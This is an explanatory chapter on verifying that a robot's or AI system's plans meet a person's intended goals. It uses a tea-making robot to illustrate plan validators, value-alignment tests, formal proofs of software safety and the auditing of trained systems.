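Even after a robot has asked its questions, its owner may want some assurance before letting it act. There are three things to check, and a plan can pass one check and fail another:

- the stated-goal check: whether the plan achieves what the person asked for, according to the planner's model
- the intended-goal check: whether the plan achieves everything the person wants, according to the planner's model
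- the model check: whether the planner's models of the world and of the person are accurate.

A program can do the stated-goal check by itself. The intended-goal check also requires information about what the person wants, and the model check requires evidence about the real kitchen and its owner.

### Checking a plan step by step

Programs called plan validators check whether a plan achieves the stated goal. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a validator that checked several thousand plans in an international planning competition. Most planning competitions use this validator, according to *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022).

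In a classical problem, a validator goes through the plan one action at a time, checking each action's preconditions and updating the state. The tea robot's shortest plan, which uses the old leaves, ends in {tea made}, which is the stated goal, so the validator accepts it. Given the intended goal, {tea made, good tea}, the validator rejects the same plan. Checking against the intended goal therefore needs no new software, but it does need someone to specify that goal, which the owner never wrote down. The four-action plan with the good leaves passes both checks. But if someone has refilled the good tin with old leaves, the owner will still get bad tea, and only the model check can detect the problem.

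VAL also handles quantities that change during an action, such as a battery's charge. A condition on such a quantity can hold at the start and end of the action but fail in between. Howey and colleagues give the example of a condition that t⁴ − 3t + 1 stays above zero between times 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at time 1, so VAL has to check whether it crosses zero along the way.

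Howey and colleagues note that some goals can't be written in any planning language because they are political, ambiguous, secret or likely to change. VAL can still confirm that a plan for such goals can be carried out, but people have to judge whether it does what they want.

Validators can have bugs too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that the validator VAL could confuse the facts "P OA OB" and "P O AOB", which look identical without the spaces. This let them construct incorrect plans that VAL accepted. They then wrote their own validator and proved that it accepts exactly the plans that meet a mathematical definition of a valid plan, using a program that checks every step of the proof. The definition is easier for people to inspect than the corresponding part of VAL because it takes 50 lines rather than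 224. The new validator was about as fast as VAL. The proof doesn't cover the part of the validator that reads in the problem, and people still have to judge whether the definition is right.

A plan validator checks plans, so it can't confirm a report that no plan exists. This matters for goal alignment, where the robot may tell its owner that their goal is out of reach. The planner would need to supply a certificate of unsolvability, which is evidence that another program can check. Abdulaziz and Lammich suggested building a verified checker for such certificates in classical planning, and *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses problems in which actions take time.

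### Three guarantees and their assumptions

The methods for recovering goals, expectations and implicit subgoals all aim to pass the intended-goal check without a complete list of what the person wants. Each comes with a guarantee that depends on several assumptions:

| | Goal alignment | Expectation alignment | Implicit subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Finds a plan for the intended goal if one exists | Never chooses a policy that violates an expectation | Finds a policy that achieves every implicit subgoal, or establishes that none exists |
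| Human's model | Known | Known, including how the person thinks the planner chooses | In a given set |
| Shared vocabulary | Fluents | States | States and actions |
| What the person may want | Facts that are true at the end of the plan they describe | To visit or avoid certain states, as every optimal policy in their model does | To pass through states that they think are unavoidable |
| Answers | Truthful | Truthful | Truthful |
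| Planner's model | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The expectation-alignment guarantee also depends on correcting the printed constraint as described earlier. Even with that correction, the robot may be unlikely to reach a wanted state. Mechergui and Sreedharan require only an occupancy above zero, so a policy with a 1% chance of reaching the kitchen satisfies an expectation to visit it. The definition in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* has a similar gap, because it covers only the journeys that reach the goal. A guide that gets a tourist to the museum one day in a hundred meets the definition if it goes through the city centre on that day. The algorithm favours policies that are more likely to reach the goal, but the guarantee doesn't cover how likely they are to reach it.

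Each assumption matters, as these cases show:

| Assumption that fails | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The human's model is known | The owner plans to use the blue tin, believing it holds good leaves. The robot wrongly thinks they believe it holds old ones. | The expected state doesn't include good tea, so the robot uses old leaves without asking. |
| The human's model is in the given set | A tourist believes that every route follows the river, but none of the robot's candidate models includes this belief. | The robot never asks about the river. |
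| The vocabulary is shared | The owner wants decaffeinated tea, but the robot has no fluent for caffeine. | The robot can't ask about caffeine or plan to avoid it. |
| The person's wishes fit the method | A tourist knows two routes and forgets to say that they want the one through the centre. | The centre isn't unavoidable in the tourist's model, so the robot doesn't ask. |
| Answers are truthful | The owner doesn't want to seem fussy and says that any leaves will do. | The robot drops good tea from the goal. |
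| The planner's model is correct | Someone has put old leaves in the good tin. | The plan makes good tea in the model and bad tea in the kitchen. |

In all six cases, the robot's plan passes the stated-goal check, and the robot has no sign that anything is wrong.

Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. For expectation alignment, Mechergui and Sreedharan need only a mapping from each of the robot's states to one of the person's. This covers people whose picture of the world is less detailed than the robot's, but not people who see a difference the robot can't, such as the one between ordinary and decaffeinated tea.

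People can test the models but can't prove them accurate from inside the planner. The robot can compare the state it predicted after each action with what its sensors detect. To test the human's model, an auditor could ask the owner which tin they think the robot will use and compare the answer with the model's prediction. A wrong prediction reveals an error, but a few correct ones don't show that the model will be right about the next request.

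### A driving test for robots

Someone who buys a robot may know nothing about how it learned what people want. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the equivalent of a driving test, a small set of questions that shows whether any given robot's behaviour fits a person's reward function. They count a policy π as aligned to within ε if

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state *s*

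where V\*(s) is the highest total reward available from *s*, according to the person's reward function, and V^π(s) is the total that the robot's policy would earn. Alignment is exact when ε is 0.

The robot's own rewards don't have to match the person's. In the house with the locked kitchen door, each step might be worth 1 to the owner in the kitchen, −5 in the nursery and 0 elsewhere. The robot maximises a reward function with unknown values *k* for the kitchen and *n* for the nursery. With γ = 0.9, going from the hall to the kitchen is worth 7.29k to the robot through the study and 7.29k + 0.9n through the nursery. It is sure to choose the study only if *n* is negative, and sure to set out at all only if *k* is positive. These two conditions imply all the others the robot has to meet in this house, so the test only needs to check these two.

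A robot with k = 10 and n = −0.01 passes because it does exactly what the owner wants in this house, even though its penalty for entering the nursery is tiny. A robot with n = 0 fails because it might take either route.

For larger problems, the tester writes down one such condition for each pair of a best action and a worse alternative in every state, then discards the redundant ones. Brown and colleagues proved that the tester can check the conditions in several ways, including asking for the robot's reward values directly or asking which of two courses of action it prefers. In the house, the two preference questions "Kitchen or hall?" and "Through the study or through the nursery?" are enough. Two questions were also enough on a small simulated island where the robot had to keep out of the water. These exact results hold only if the robot reliably maximises its reward function, answers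 accurately, and builds its rewards from the same features as the person.

Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only watch what the robot does. A robot that picks its route at random will choose the study ten times in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, and more observations reduce that chance but never remove it. Brown and colleagues tried several rules for choosing which situations to test. The most accurate rule was to test the robot along a few informative routes, and it was nearly perfect on simulated grids.

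Some people can't write down their reward function but can say which of two options they prefer. In a driving simulation, a program built a test from such comparisons. With simulated people, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. That is well short of what a safety test would need, especially if many of the errors were misaligned cars that passed.

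The test also depends on the model used to build it. Suppose the owner builds it from their own model, in which the kitchen door is open. The test then requires only that *k* is positive and *n* is less than 0.9*k*. A robot with *k* = 1 and *n* = 0.5 passes, although it likes being in the nursery. In the real house, where the door is locked, the nursery route is worth 7.74 to this robot and the study route 7.29, so it takes the nursery route and wakes the baby.

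Brown and colleagues proved that a tester who can build any environment, and read the robot's complete policy in it, needs only two environments to verify approximate alignment across every environment with the same states and rewards. In principle, this could solve the problem, since it covers the house both with the door open and with it locked. The proof relies on the fact that two reward functions lead to similarly good behaviour everywhere if they are close enough in every state. At γ = 0.9, for example, if the rewards differ by at most 0.05 in each state, the person loses at most 1 in total discounted reward. But the test would be hard to carry out, because the tester must read a complete policy in each environment, and few owners could build the environments.

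Later researchers have checked alignment in other ways. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) measures how far a robot's path strays from one that a person demonstrated. This measure is simple and works on a physical robot, but it could penalise a different path that the person would have liked just as much. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) draws requirements from a population instead of relying on a single true reward function, and examines whether a system will also meet requirements from that population that it hasn't seen. Its guarantees don't establish whether the population captures what people intend.

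### Choosing what to prove

A more ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system is safe before anyone uses it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes systems with three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model. Such a proof could cover situations that nobody thought to test.

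People write the specification, and they can make the same mistakes in it as in a goal or a reward function. A homeowner might specify that a robot must reach the kitchen and never enter the bathroom or the garden. They don't want it in the nursery either, but they leave that out because they think the kitchen door is open and the robot won't need to go that way. A verifier could then correctly prove that a route through the nursery meets the specification.

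The objection is weaker when a specification covers only a few serious harms than when it is meant to capture everything a particular person wants. A rule such as "never start a fire" doesn't depend on which tea someone likes, and many people can review it and reuse it for thousands of requests.

Writing the proof used to be a large obstacle in itself. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) explains that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification, was too expensive for almost everyone. That changed in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such work had historically taken experts years.

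According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 specific test programs built from the libraries will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment.

Choosing what to prove was unusually easy here. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that software automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Almost nobody wants a program to crash, so there was no need to ask each library's users what it should do. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data-compression library, follows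 its published standard, in which experts had already agreed on what the software should do.

No written specification exists for how one person likes their tea. A proof that an image library never crashes doesn't show that it displays the right picture. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove, and methods for finding out what people want become more useful.

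Proofs also depend on an accurate model of the system around the software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz tests on another version of zlib, written and verified in the programming language Lean. The tests uncovered a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run.

### What an auditor can inspect

An explicit human model lets an auditor trace a failure to its cause. Suppose the owner asks for tea, describes a plan and gets tea made from the old leaves. The robot has saved its models, its questions, the answers and its final plan. The auditor can narrow down what went wrong:

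| What the auditor finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The expected state doesn't include good tea | The robot has the owner's beliefs wrong, or the owner's plan left something out |
| The robot asked about good tea, and the owner said it didn't matter | A wrong answer |
| The final plan achieves good tea in the robot's model | An error in the robot's model of the kitchen |
| The owner asked for good tea, but the final plan doesn't achieve it | A software bug |

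Without a separate human model, an auditor who sees only the request and the plan can't tell a misunderstanding from a deliberate choice of the old leaves.

A trained system may have no objective that an auditor can read, but researchers can try to reconstruct one from its behaviour. *IR³* (2026) does this for language models, and warns that a reconstructed reward function can match the original on average but differ where it matters most for training. To test for this, *IR³* trained a new model on the reconstructed reward. The new model recovered 96–99% of the improvement from the original training, as measured by the original reward. This is good evidence that the reconstruction captured most of what the training rewarded, but it doesn't show that the system pursues that reward in every situation, or that the reward is what people wanted.

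Brown and colleagues' exact tests assume a system that reliably maximises a reward function, so they don't fill this gap. Without that assumption, the auditor may have only observed behaviour to go on, and no finite number of tests can prove exact alignment from behaviour alone.

An auditor can still check a trained system's plan before the system acts. If a language model writes a plan for making tea, a validator can test the plan against the goal {tea made, good tea}, like any other plan. The auditor doesn't need to know why the language model chose it, but does need an accurate model of the kitchen, the right goal, and a way to ensure the system carries out only the plan that passed.
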